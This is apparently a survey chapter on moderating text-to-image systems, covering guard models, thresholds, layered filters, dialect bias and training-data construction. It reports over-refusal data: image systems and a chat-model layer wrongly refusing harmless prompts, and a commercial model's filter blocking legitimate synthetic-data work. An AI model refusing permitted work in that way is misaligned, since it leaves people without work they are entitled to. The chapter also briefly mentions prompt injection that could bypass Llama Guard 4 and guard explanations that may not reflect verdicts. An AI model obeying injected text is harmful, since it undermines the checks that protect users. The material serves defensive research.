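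On UnsafeBench, the first stage raised the F1 score from 41.7 to 67.0, and the second raised it to 72.2. Without the added details, the first stage reached only 53.2. But UnsafeBench has one fixed policy, so these gains are weak evidence that the model can adapt to a new one.

The results on SafeEditBench are much weaker. A version with only the reinforcement stage scored 45.6 overall, below the untrained model's 48.7. A version that also trained on edited picture pairs reached 49.4, but a lead of 0.7 points means little with so few test pictures. The comparison leaves out the full two-stage model. SafeGuard-VL beat the specialised guard models, including LlavaGuard-7B at 44.2 and ShieldGemma 2 at 27.5, but an operator who expects to change policies often would do about as well with the untrained model.

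### Training on the same picture under opposite rules

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured policy changes more directly. Its benchmark has 2,000 test items but only 265 pictures, because each picture appears with several policies. Three vision-language models recorded what was visible in each picture, such as a weapon or a medical setting, and fixed rules turned those facts into a label for each policy. People who judged a sample without seeing the labels agreed with 88% to 90% of them.

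The policy shift score uses pairs of items that have the same picture and harm category but opposite correct verdicts. A model gets credit for a pair only if both of its answers are right. A model that ignores the policy would get half the answers right but score zero.

| Model | F1 | Policy shift score | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 | 278 ms |
| SafeGuard-VL, reinforcement stage only | 51.0 | 4.0 | 154 ms |
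| ShieldGemma 2 | 36.1 | 4.5 | 134 ms |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no safety training | 20.6 | 4.8 | 273 ms |
| QwenGuard-7B | 39.2 | 9.6 | 212 ms |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 | 1,038 ms |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 | 5,964 ms |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 | 164 ms |

Reinforcement learning made SafeGuard-VL better at recognising harmful pictures but not at adjusting to changed rules. Its F1 score is far higher than that of the model it started from, while its policy shift score is slightly lower. The test may be unfair to some of the guard models, since every item contains seven policies and Google trained ShieldGemma 2 to apply one at a time. Even so, scores below 10 suggest that operators should test these models before relying on them to follow an edited policy.

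PolicyShiftGuard, the team's own model, also starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The first round of training shuffles the order and names of the policies, so that the model can't rely on their position. The second uses pairs in which one policy permits a picture and another forbids it. Besides the ordinary loss, the model minimises

max(0, m − (s₊ − s₋))

where s₊ is its score for "unsafe" under the policy that forbids the picture, s₋ is its score under the policy that permits it, and m is the gap that the developers want. Take the plush dog with m = 1. If the model scores the photograph at 0.9 when toy dogs count as dogs and at 0.6 when they don't, the loss is 0.7. It falls to zero only when the change of rule moves the score by at least 1.

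Removing this term cut the average F1 score from 76.9 to 59.2, so extra data alone doesn't explain the improvement. A version that wrote out its reasoning and was then trained with reinforcement learning reached only 64.6. Song and colleagues used a different form of reinforcement learning from SafeGuard-VL's, so their result doesn't directly refute Piao and colleagues. But supervised training can evidently teach a model to follow policies if the examples can't be answered correctly without reading them. SafeGuard-VL's best result on SafeEditBench also came from matched pairs, though of pictures. PolicyShiftGuard-7B scored 61.7 on SafeEditBench.

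PolicyShiftGuard-7B still classified only 69.9% of items correctly under new kinds of policy, compared with 86.3% under the kinds it had seen in training.

### New categories and the wording of a policy

A guard model that follows its written policy can make finer distinctions than a fixed classifier. When Helff and colleagues ran LlavaGuard on ImageNet, it flagged about 20,000 pictures, compared with about 40,000 for Q16. LlavaGuard put 36,000 pictures in its category for weapons and drugs but classified only 11,000 of them as violations. Nobody checked every picture by hand, so the lower total doesn't prove greater accuracy, but the researchers' inspection suggested that Q16 had failed to separate harmless pictures of weapons from illegal ones.

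Some guard models can also detect categories they weren't trained on. Xu and colleagues tested SafeVision-8B on eight categories missing from its training data, including alcohol, gambling and cults. They gave it a definition and four text examples of each category, so they didn't need to collect new harmful images. The model did about as well as GPT-4o and much better than LlavaGuard and Llama Guard 3. The smaller SafeVision-2B kept using its original categories instead. Google makes a more limited claim for ShieldGemma 2, which accepts any policy but was trained on only three.

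How an operator writes the policy affects the model's results. SafeVision-8B did best with detailed examples in a structured format, and its accuracy fell when it received many more than four examples. On Google's test for sexual content, LlavaGuard's F1 score was 63.0% with its own policy and 80.0% with Google's. Part of that difference is expected, because the test's correct labels followed Google's policy. An operator who rewrites a policy should therefore measure the error rates again, even if the meaning is intended to stay the same.

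A model that follows written instructions may also follow instructions hidden in the material it is checking. Meta warns that this kind of attack, called prompt injection, could bypass Llama Guard 4. Judging words and pictures together is also difficult. Google says ShieldGemma 2 is not designed to judge harmless-looking pictures made harmful by the text written on them.

### Time, cost and the value of a stated reason

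Artificial Analysis' text-only comparison, *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, notes that a guardrail adds time and cost to every request, even harmless ones. For pictures, the amount added depends mostly on how much the model writes. SafeVision-8B takes 0.065 seconds to give a label and 0.313 seconds if it includes an explanation, while GPT-4o took about five seconds in the same tests. InGuard's developers needed 5 to 28 seconds to generate a picture, so SafeVision would add little to the wait in either mode, whereas GPT-4o could double it. ShieldGemma 2 needs a separate run for each policy, although the operator can reuse the shared part of the computation.

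Longer reasoning sometimes improves a model's policy shift score. The score of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a general model, rose from 18.6 to 29.8 when it reasoned before answering, but the time per picture rose from about 0.1 to 13 seconds. GuardReasoner-VL-7B, a guard model designed to reason, took 3.3 seconds per picture and scored only 10.5.

A guard model's stated reason could help a human reviewer or a user who wants to appeal, if it is correct. When Helff and colleagues had people check LlavaGuard's output on several collections, the reviewers agreed with 88% of the verdicts and 81% of the reasons, so in at least 7% of cases they accepted the verdict but not the reason. SafeVision's explanations scored 8.99 out of 10, but that score came from GPT-4o rather than from people.

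A guard model's stated reason may not be the basis for its verdict, even when it is convincing. LlavaGuard writes the verdict first, then the category, then the reason, so the reason can't have influenced the verdict. It was also trained on justifications for verdicts that someone had already fixed. A model trained this way would probably justify a wrong verdict just as fluently, so a reviewer should look at the image before reading the explanation.

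### Rewriting the request with VALOR

A language model can also apply a written policy by changing the request. Zhao, Chen and colleagues introduced one such system, VALOR, at a 2026 conference in *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation*. It works in three stages and needs no fine-tuning.

VALOR's first stage, detection, looks for forbidden words and compares the prompt's embedding with those of known unsafe phrases. It also checks for combinations that are objectionable only together, such as a solemn place and an inappropriate act, and flags the prompt if it resembles both parts. It then analyzes the prompt's grammar to find prohibitions, because image generators handle negation badly and may draw the very thing a prompt says is forbidden.

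In the second stage, a language model rewrites each flagged prompt. Its instructions depend on the type of problem and list what to remove and what to use instead. The result is ordinary text that any generator can use, whereas the repairs in InGuard and SafeGuider need access to the text encoder. In the third stage, a checker examines the picture. If the picture fails, VALOR adds a phrase to the prompt asking for a respectful illustration and generates a new picture. The published design does not check this second picture, so an operator would have to add that step.

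With VALOR, the share of safe pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 on sexual prompts from I2P rose from 67.9% to 92.7%. The smallest of the four language models tested, with 1.8 billion parameters, missed about a third of the prompts with ambiguous intentions, while the others missed at most 8%. VALOR added between 0.6 and 2.5 seconds per prompt, which more than doubled the time for Stable Diffusion 1.4 in the slowest case but made little difference to Stable Diffusion 3.5, which already took over 35 seconds.

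Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time, using prompts that combine harmless elements in objectionable ways. The full system produced safe pictures 96.8% of the time. A version that skipped detection reached 97.3%, but it rewrote every prompt, including harmless ones, whereas the full system altered 6.5% of harmless prompts. In this test, the detectors let most harmless prompts through unchanged but did not make the pictures safer.

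## Thresholds, rare events and combined filters

ncii-guard-v02 was right about 87% of the prompts it flagged on its test set, where 7% of the prompts were harmful. On a service where harmful requests are much rarer, the same filter at the same threshold could be wrong about most of the prompts it flags.

### Precision when harmful requests are rare

Let π be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. Out of N requests, πN are harmful, and the filter flags rπN of those. The other (1 − π)N are harmless, and it flags f(1 − π)N of them. Precision is the harmful share of everything flagged, so N cancels out:

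precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

At a threshold of 0.5, hfmlsoc's filter caught 60 of 70 harmful prompts (r = 0.857) and flagged 9 of 910 harmless ones (f = 0.0099). The table applies these rates to a million requests.

| Base rate | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 857 | 9,880 | 8% |
| 1% | 8,571 | 9,791 | 47% |
| 7.1% (test set) | 61,224 | 9,184 | 87% |
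| 60% | 514,286 | 3,956 | 99% |

The last row uses the traffic that Bouchaud and Semenzin logged, in which 73% of requests were sexual and 83% of those sought to undress or sexualise someone. Half of this filter's flags are correct when the base rate is about 1.1%, slightly above its false-positive rate.

hfmlsoc warns that even at a precision of 0.951, about one flagged prompt in twenty is a false alarm. That holds for the test set. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, four flagged prompts in five would be false alarms at the same threshold.

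All these figures assume that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same when the base rate changes, which is doubtful. For example, the filter works only in English, while the logged requests came in 33 languages, so the 99% figure may not hold for that traffic. The rates themselves are also uncertain. The 95% Wilson interval for 9 false alarms in 910 runs from 0.5% to 1.9%, so precision at a base rate of 0.1% could be from 4% to 14%.

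A filter can have low precision and still turn away only a small share of its users. In every row of the table, the filter flags about 1% of harmless requests. But people make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, and 1% of that would be 40 million.

### When any filter can block

Most services run several checks and refuse a request if any of them flags it. Suppose one filter misses 15% of harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless ones, while a second misses 10% and flags 2%.

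Two filters might miss 15% and 10% of harmful requests and wrongly flag 1% and 2% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent and the system blocks any request that either filter flags, it misses 0.15 × 0.10 = 1.5% of harmful requests. It passes 0.99 × 0.98 = 97.02% of harmless requests and wrongly blocks the other 2.98%, just under the 3% sum of the two filters' false-alarm rates.

If the errors overlap as much as possible, the first filter misses everything that the second misses, and the second flags every harmless request that the first flags. The pair then misses 10% and wrongly blocks 2%, the same as the second filter alone.

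| Rule | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Precision at a 0.1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First filter alone | 15% | 1% | 8% |
| Second filter alone | 10% | 2% | 4% |
| Either can block, independent errors | 1.5% | 2.98% | 3% |
| Either can block, fully correlated errors | 10% | 2% | 4% |
| Both must agree, independent errors | 23.5% | 0.02% | 79% |

For cases in between, let a and b be the two miss rates and ρ the correlation between the misses. The share that both filters miss is

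ab + ρ·√(a(1 − a)·b(1 − b))

With ρ = 0.3, the pair misses 4.7%, three times as much as if the errors were independent. The same formula gives the overlap in false alarms, but with the correlation between false alarms. In the worst case, the misses overlap completely and the false alarms don't overlap, so the pair misses 10% and wrongly blocks 3%.

Filters might miss the same requests because they were trained on the same data or use the same text encoder. Some requests may also be hard for any filter to recognise.

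### Measured overlap between filters

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 provides enough data to calculate how much the errors of two working filters overlap. Prompts designed to break the rules produced 3,112 pictures, and an automatic grader judged 685 of them to be violations. The prompt check caught 77.2% of those and the image check caught 87.3%. If the checks' errors were independent, about 20 violations would have passed both. The actual number was 27, or 3.9%, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.08. In the model's thinking mode, 12.5% of violations passed both checks, compared with the 12.0% expected if errors were independent.

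The prompt check therefore seems to have added real protection. However, the grader may share some of the filters' blind spots, and a forbidden picture that all three missed wouldn't appear in the count. The card also gives no rate of wrongful blocks, so it doesn't show whether adding the second filter stopped more acceptable requests.

Experiments on text chatbots had worse results. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around an older language model and attacked them separately and in combination. None of the four pairs they tested let through fewer harmful requests than its stronger member alone, partly because four of the seven safeguards stopped almost nothing under attack.

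Alotaibi and Ahmed's results on harmless requests are more relevant to image services. They predicted from each safeguard's own refusals that the full set would refuse 60% of 100 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones. It refused 83%, including 23 prompts that no safeguard had refused on its own. Some of the safeguards change the prompt or the model's instructions, so the safeguards behave differently when combined. An image system that rewrites prompts before checking them again could have the same problem, which is a reason to test the whole system as well as its parts.

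Blocking on any flag makes more sense when a false alarm does little harm. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) used this rule in *MONET* to clean a collection of training images for text-to-image models. They ran two public detectors of explicit content and one of their own, and removed any image that at least one of them flagged. They reasoned that the detectors fail in different ways, so the rule would minimise misses but cause some false alarms.

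The rule removed 1.19 million pictures, about 1% of the pool at that stage, so the combined false-positive rate can't have been much above 1%. Losing a few harmless pictures hardly matters in a collection of more than 100 million, unless most of the lost ones are of the same kind. But in a live service, each false alarm would affect someone waiting for a picture.

### How often image services refuse harmless requests

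OpenAI measured both sides of this trade-off for GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025. The system already had checks on prompts and generated images, and OpenAI tested what changed when the chat model could also refuse requests. Some of the test prompts came from red teamers, people who look for inputs that a system handles wrongly.

| Source of prompts | Unsafe output, before | Unsafe output, after | Wrongful refusals, before | Wrongful refusals, after |
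|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red teamers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Automated red teaming | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the human red teamers' prompts, the extra layer removed about a third of the unsafe output but more than doubled the wrongful refusals. On prompts meant to resemble real use, it changed both rates by only 0.3 percentage points. A filter's rate of wrongful refusals therefore depends heavily on which harmless prompts the tester chooses.

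Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared five image systems, all now old, in *OVERT*. They had a language model write harmless prompts that look harmful, such as ones about violence in video games, and kept those that another model often refused. They also made harmful versions of these prompts. They counted a response to a harmful prompt as safe if the system refused or drew something harmless.

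| System | Harmless prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with a safety checker | 2.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL-E 3, developer interface | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| DALL-E 3, ChatGPT version | 51.7% | 82.5% |

Safer systems generally refused more harmless prompts (rank correlation 0.898). But the developer version of DALL-E 3 was safer than both Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro while refusing fewer harmless prompts. So the trade-off isn't fixed, and a better detector can reduce both kinds of error. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the two versions of DALL-E 3 had the same filters but different policies, which would make the difference between them more like a change of threshold.

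For illegal activities, FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5% of the harmless prompts but only 58.4% of the harmful ones. Changing the threshold could not fix this, because the filter was responding to the wrong features.

These percentages are much higher than ordinary users would have experienced, because the researchers chose prompts that were likely to cause refusals. InGuard's benign disturbance rate is a similar measure, but it also counts pictures that the system visibly changed.

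### Different error rates for different dialects

A filter's average error rates can hide large differences between groups of users. Kim and colleagues, whose results for standard American English appeared earlier, also tested the filters on five other varieties of English. They used GPT-5.4 to translate each of their 4,616 prompts into all five, producing 23,080 variants. Each variant describes the same picture as its original, so a change in the error rate should come from the wording. To check the translations, they had another model translate the variants back, and automatic scores for meaning and toxicity hardly changed.

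| Variety of English | NSFW-T recall | NSFW-T false positives | LatentGuard recall | LatentGuard false positives | OpenAI moderation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 71.6% | 15.6% | 37.3% | 3.8% | 30.0% |
| African American | 88.1% | 32.4% | 52.4% | 8.1% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 76.1% | 43.8% | 45.2% | 2.8% | 28.2% |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 74.1% | 21.3% | 41.9% | 8.6% | 28.5% |
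| Indian | 69.4% | 15.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 73.2% | 8.0% | 41.7% | 6.5% | 25.4% |

For African American English, NSFW-T's recall and false positive rate both rose by about 16 points, as if its threshold had been lowered. Chicano English users would have fared worse, because the filter flagged 44% of their harmless prompts while recall rose by less than five points. The random typos described earlier changed the prompts' embeddings just as much but barely affected false positives, so the filter seems to react to dialect specifically, not to unusual text in general.

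Kim and colleagues call this a "dialect penalty", but NSFW-T did better on Jamaican English than on standard English. They also describe LatentGuard's higher recall on dialect prompts as over-flagging, although catching more harmful prompts is not an error in itself. OpenAI's service, by contrast, missed more harmful prompts in dialect, and its false-positive rate was at most 0.25% in every variety of English. It also caught fewer harmful prompts in Bavarian than in standard German (24.1% compared with 31.9%), and fewer in Egyptian Arabic than in standard Arabic.

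The problem arises mainly when software processes the text. Without safeguards, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced pictures with similar harm scores for all the dialects. PromptGuard, which adds learned safety tokens to the prompt, made 20% of harmless pictures match the request much less closely when the prompt was in standard English, and 40% to 50% when it was in a dialect. Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the denoising process, had this effect on less than 1% of pictures in standard English and in every dialect. The measure is rough, because a picture can also match less closely if its quality or style has changed.

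The researchers looked for a fix by retraining the type of network that NSFW-T uses. When the training data contained only standard English, false-positive rates for the dialects differed from the standard rate by an average of 11.5 points. Replacing 0.5% of the training prompts with dialect ones cut this gap to 5.2 points. Sampling equally from every dialect and label during training reduced it to 3.0. GroupDRO, which also minimises the loss for the worst-performing group, reached 2.9, so most of the improvement came from the sampling.

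When 1% of the training prompts were in dialect, about 40 prompts, the gap was below 0.2 points even with ordinary training. It would be risky to expect the same on a real service, because the task was probably easy. The harmful prompts and the harmless photo captions came from different sources, and classifiers trained with that little dialect data got over 99% of the test prompts right. Also, no native speakers wrote or checked the dialect prompts. An operator would do better to collect real prompts from its users and measure the error rates for each group.

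### Choosing a threshold

To choose a threshold, an operator has to decide how many wrongful refusals it would accept to stop one more harmful picture. If a miss costs M and a wrongful refusal costs B, the average cost per request is

π(1 − r)·M + (1 − π)f·B

Raising ncii-guard-v02's threshold from 0.5 to 0.935 cuts false alarms on the test set from nine to three but adds two misses. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the higher threshold would refuse about 6,590 fewer harmless requests per million requests and miss 29 more harmful ones. The lower threshold is then better only if a miss is more than about 230 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. If 60% of requests are harmful, the lower threshold is better unless a wrongful refusal is more than six times as bad as a miss.

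The figure of 230 is rough because it depends on so few test prompts. It also assumes ordinary spelling. On altered text, the higher threshold loses more than twice as much recall, and if all harmful requests were altered this way, the break-even point would be about 100.

If a score s were the true probability of harm, blocking would be worthwhile whenever s·M exceeds (1 − s)·B, which means whenever

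s > B / (B + M)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the threshold on the probability of harm would be 0.01. But a classifier's score s reflects the base rate in its training data, which was 8.9% for ncii-guard-v02. To correct for this, the operator multiplies the odds s/(1 − s) by the odds of harm in real traffic and divides by the odds in the training data. At a real base rate of 0.1%, a score of 0.5 corresponds to about a 1% probability of harm, so the threshold on the original score would be close to 0.5. This assumes that the scores were accurate to begin with and that only the base rate has changed.

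M and B are hard to estimate because missed requests and wrongful refusals affect different people. When a filter misses a request to undress someone in a photograph, that person is harmed and may never find out which service made the picture. When it wrongly refuses a request, the user knows at once and can complain. An operator that relied on complaints would hear mostly about refusals and would probably set the threshold too high.

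The seriousness of an error also depends on the type of harm and on what happens after a flag. Missing a gory cartoon is less serious than missing a sexual picture of a real person, so each category should have its own threshold. A wrongful account ban is much harder to undo than a wrongful refusal, which the user can usually fix by rewording the request, so it makes sense to require stronger evidence for a ban.

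### When people can review the decisions

Human review allows a lower threshold because a flag no longer has to lead to a refusal. An operator could allow requests that score below 0.10, block those that score 0.95 or more and send the rest to reviewers. On ncii-guard-v02's test set, reviewers would see 5 harmful prompts and 9 harmless ones.

At a base rate of 0.1%, however, the middle group would have about 71 harmful and 9,880 harmless requests per million. If each took 30 seconds to review, a reviewer would spend about 70 minutes for every harmful request found and would read many innocent users' requests. A second automatic filter could shorten the queue before review, but some more harmful requests would be missed. Review also takes too long for a user who expects a picture within seconds, so it suits appeals and account bans better than individual refusals.

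In *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), the British regulator Ofcom proposes rules for hash matching, which compares pictures with digital fingerprints of known abusive images. Under the draft, providers balancing precision against recall should consider how common the abuse is on their service, what share of detections are false and how well their processes catch those errors. They should review the balance at least every six months and keep a written record of their reasons. Ofcom expected the changes to take effect in autumn 2026, according to the news service Wired-Gov. The same considerations apply to classifiers, although the draft doesn't cover them.

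Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) recommends more review when a provider favours recall, since false alarms are then more likely. Less review may be appropriate if the technology is reliable and waiting for a human reviewer would leave an abusive image online. Providers should also consider whether a mistake could cause a user to lose income or access to the service, and how quickly they could reverse the mistake.

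Ofcom also wants people to check some of the content that the system did not flag, because that is the only way to find its misses. Random sampling would be inefficient. At a base rate of 0.1%, ncii-guard-v02 would miss about 143 harmful requests per million, so a reviewer who read 10,000 unflagged requests would expect to find one or two. Ofcom also suggests other approaches, including user reports, complaints and stratified sampling, which divides content into groups and samples each separately. An operator could use stratified sampling to check more of the requests that scored just below the threshold.

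## Training a detector when real examples are rare

A team building a detector for a new service has no labelled requests to train it on, and can't collect any until the service is running and already needs the detector. Launching the service doesn't fully solve this cold-start problem, because some harmful requests are so rare that a random sample contains almost none.

Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, explain how OpenAI dealt with the shortage of real examples when it built its moderation endpoint for text sent to language models, not image prompts. Of the user prompts they sampled, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. At that rate, finding 1,000 hateful threats would require reading about 5.9 million prompts, which would take over 16,000 hours at ten seconds each.

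Models trained on public datasets instead of real user prompts did badly on OpenAI's traffic. Real prompts were usually much longer and often included worked examples for the language model to imitate, while the public data were mostly short texts from sources such as Twitter and Wikipedia. The public datasets' definitions of harm also differed from OpenAI's. Perspective, Jigsaw's service for detecting toxic comments, beat OpenAI's model on four of five categories in a Jigsaw dataset, but OpenAI's model did better on data labelled under OpenAI's own policy.

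Public collections of image prompts have similar problems. Leng and colleagues used two of them. One keeps only the 500 toxic prompts that best describe their pictures, so it leaves out vague requests. The other inserts unsafe phrases into a single fixed sentence, so it has almost no variety in wording.

### Letting the model choose what people label

Markov and colleagues used active learning, in which the current model helps choose the examples that people label next. They took a large random sample of traffic, masked personal information and scored every prompt with their latest model. Three streams then selected prompts in parallel:

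- Random selection kept part of the training data similar to ordinary traffic.
- A second stream drew from prompts that scored above a threshold in some category and were therefore likely to be harmful.
- A third stream, known as uncertainty sampling, took prompts that scored close to 0.5, where a label should teach the model most.

The team then grouped the selected prompts by metadata and weighted each group by the square root of its size. A group of 10,000 prompts would therefore count ten times as much as a group of 100, rather than a hundred times.

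To test the method, Markov and colleagues started with 6,000 labelled public examples and ran three rounds of training. In each round, the model scored 500,000 prompts from real traffic, and the team labelled about 2,000 of them. In a parallel experiment, the team chose the prompts at random. The table shows how many of the chosen prompts were harmful.

| Category | Random sampling | Active learning | Ratio |
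|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2 |
| Hate with threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17.1 |

The ratio of 22 for hateful threats is uncertain because it may rest on very few examples. If the percentages refer to the roughly 6,000 prompts labelled in each experiment, random sampling found about two hateful threats and active learning found about 40. The ratio for sexual content is more reliable, since it would compare about 90 prompts with 1,500. Detection improved more with active learning than with random sampling in every category.

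A model can still confidently score harmful prompts as safe. Only the random stream would select those prompts, and it finds very few. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes a way to look for such misses among images. The company wanted to remove violent and sexual images from its generator's training data, and started with a few hundred positive and negative examples per category. It trained hundreds of versions of the classifier, each with a different part of the labelled data held back, and noted which harmful images they misclassified. It then searched its unlabelled collection for similar images and had people label them.

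To reduce false alarms, OpenAI also had people label pictures that the classifier flagged at a very low threshold. Most of these were harmless, which spared the labellers some disturbing material. OpenAI's account shows that active learning is practical for images, but it doesn't report how many labels either technique saved.

### Checking the labels

How often a labeller and an auditor agree is a poor measure of the labeller's accuracy when harm is rare. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a labeller who marks everything as safe will agree with the auditor 99.9% of the time. For each category, Markov and colleagues therefore checked ten prompts that labellers had marked as harmful and ten that the model had scored above 0.5. The first ten show which harmful labels were wrong, and the second ten can include harmful prompts that a labeller marked as safe. The team then calculated an F1 score,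 treating the auditor's labels as correct.

They also searched the whole training set for labelling mistakes by splitting it in two, training a model on each half and using it to score the other half. They flagged prompts whose scores contradicted their labels and audited a random sample of them. If more than 30% of the sample was mislabelled, people relabelled every flagged prompt. For the first version of its filter, hfmlsoc similarly relabelled by hand about 1,400 examples whose labels contradicted a trained model's predictions. Neither check would find an error that labellers make consistently, because the model would learn the same error.

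Labeling only the prompt isn't enough for image systems, because the same prompt can produce both safe and unsafe pictures. The dataset for *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* has ten pictures for each of 7,640 prompts, and about 54% of the pictures are unsafe.

The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes how OpenAI trained an image classifier for sexual content. OpenAI first labelled each picture by running a text filter on its prompt, which mislabelled many safe pictures. It then scored the pictures with a Microsoft image service and checked 1,024 of them by hand to choose a threshold for relabelling the rest.

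### Writing the missing examples

Markov and colleagues also used synthetic data. They had almost no public examples of self-harm or graphic violence to start from, so they asked GPT-3 to write some. Their instructions varied the narrator, the type of text and the writing level, and could forbid the phrase "self-harm" so that the detector would not just learn to look for it. If a category was still rare after several rounds of active learning, they showed GPT-3 real examples and had people label the new texts it wrote.

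A third kind of synthetic data corrected a bias in an early version of the classifier, which had labelled the phrase "black women" as hateful. The team wrote sentence templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled them with either a group of people or an object, such as a black blanket. They labelled only the sentences about people as hateful, so neither the insult nor the name of a group alone determined the label.

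In a separate experiment, adding more synthetic data made the classifier worse. Markov and colleagues had generated twice as many examples as their labelled training set contained, and assumed that each one matched its instructions. Other researchers had reported gains from similar data, but often with only a handful of real labels. Markov and colleagues suspect that errors in the synthetic data did more harm in their case because they already had a large, clean dataset.

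### Making public data and real traffic look alike

The team also tried domain-adversarial training, a form of domain adaptation, which means adjusting a model trained on one kind of data to work on another. It uses labelled public data and unlabelled traffic. A feature extractor f_z turns each text into a list of numbers, and a classifier predicts the harm category from that list. A second network, the critic f_d, tries to give public texts and real traffic different scores. Its objective is

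L_d = |E_public[f_d(f_z(x))] − E_traffic[f_d(f_z(x))]|

where E is the average over texts from that source. If the critic's average score were 0.7 for public texts and 0.2 for traffic, L_d would be 0.5. The critic tries to increase this gap while the feature extractor tries to close it, so the full objective is

min over θ_z, θ_c of (L_c + λ · max over θ_d of L_d)

Here L_c is the ordinary classification loss, and θ_z, θ_c and θ_d are the weights of the feature extractor, classifier and critic. The team set λ to 0.01 and kept the critic's weights between −0.01 and 0.01 so it couldn't widen the gap just by making its scores larger. If training succeeds, the features no longer show where a text came from, and the classifier has to rely on what both sources share.

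The next table compares ordinary and adversarial training on three datasets. The first has about 90,000 public examples, the second adds 69,000 curated synthetic ones, and the third also adds 60,000 labelled prompts from real traffic. Each score is the area under the precision-recall curve on real traffic. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores about the base rate.

| Category | Public, ordinary | Public, adversarial | Plus synthetic, ordinary | Plus synthetic, adversarial | Plus traffic, ordinary | Plus traffic, adversarial |
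|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.730 | 0.726 | 0.745 | 0.943 | 0.939 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.491 | 0.551 | 0.476 | 0.843 | 0.818 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.281 | 0.086 | 0.296 | 0.621 | 0.632 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.453 | 0.093 | 0.507 | 0.443 | 0.533 |

With ordinary training, the synthetic examples raised the hate score from 0.417 to 0.551, but the graphic violence score fell from 0.165 to 0.093. Adversarial training helped most when the team had no labelled traffic. Combining the two methods did not always work well, and adversarial training on the synthetic data lowered the hate score to 0.476.

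Labelled traffic produced the largest gains in most categories, including self-harm, where the score rose from 0.086 to 0.621. The validation set had only about 5,500 prompts, so the scores for the rarest categories may depend on a few examples.

### What carries over to image prompts

The audits should work for image prompts with little change, because they depend on how rare harm is, not on what the text is for. Active learning will probably work too. The benefits of synthetic templates and adversarial training are less certain, since Markov and colleagues tested both methods only on text moderation.

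Harmful requests may also be more common on an image service than in the traffic Markov and colleagues sampled. Only 1.49% of their random sample was sexual, but sexual requests made up most of the traffic to the image-editing demos that Bouchaud and Faddoul describe. A service with traffic like that could find plenty of sexual requests by random sampling and would need active learning mainly for rarer harms.

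### Building data for text-to-image detectors

One way to make prompts that reliably lead to harmful images is to start from existing images. To build RevGen, the dataset behind *InGuard*, researchers had a vision-language model write English and Chinese prompts intended to reproduce images from the internet. They had few images of copyrighted characters, so they used a language model to insert characters into ordinary prompts. They then grouped similar prompts and limited how many they took from each group.

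On Z-Image-Turbo, RevGen's pornographic prompts produced a disallowed picture about four times as often as I2P's. But a model wrote RevGen's prompts by describing finished pictures in detail. Users who type only a few words, or reword a refused request, may write quite differently.

*GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman et al., 2026) combined 82,000 image-prompt pairs from eight public datasets. One vision-language model wrote the missing prompts, and another labelled every image as safe, nude or violent. The detector classified 88% of the held-out images correctly, but the second model had labelled those images too, so the figure measures agreement with that model, including any mistakes it makes consistently.

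Training on pairs of text prompts avoids the work of preparing training images. In *PromptSafe*, Jing, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite unsafe prompts as safe ones. They kept a pair only if the two prompts had a CLIP similarity of at least 0.7 and an image checker passed the picture generated from the safe one. They used the remaining 572 pairs to train an embedding that steers the generator towards safe pictures. Preparing the data took less than a hundredth of the time needed for PromptGuard, which relies on edited images. A detector could learn from the same kind of pairs, as Latent Guard does.

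Safety measures can make synthetic data hard to produce. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish text classifier whose developers asked a commercial language model for 200 examples about self-harm. The model's content filter let only 14 through, so they built the examples from word templates instead. When hfmlsoc needed harmful editing requests, several large open-weight models refused to write them, so it used Cursor Grok 4.5. Developers may not be allowed to hold any examples of child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic.

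### Collecting hard negatives

Explicit pictures are easy to find online, but harmless pictures that a classifier misclassifies as explicit are harder to collect. Sarridis and colleagues trained a first classifier and ran it on 99.2 million unlabelled Flickr photographs. They labelled the photographs it classified as explicit with high confidence as harmless, and used them in the next round of training. Most of these were false alarms, because Flickr has little explicit material, but some must have been explicit and therefore labelled incorrectly.

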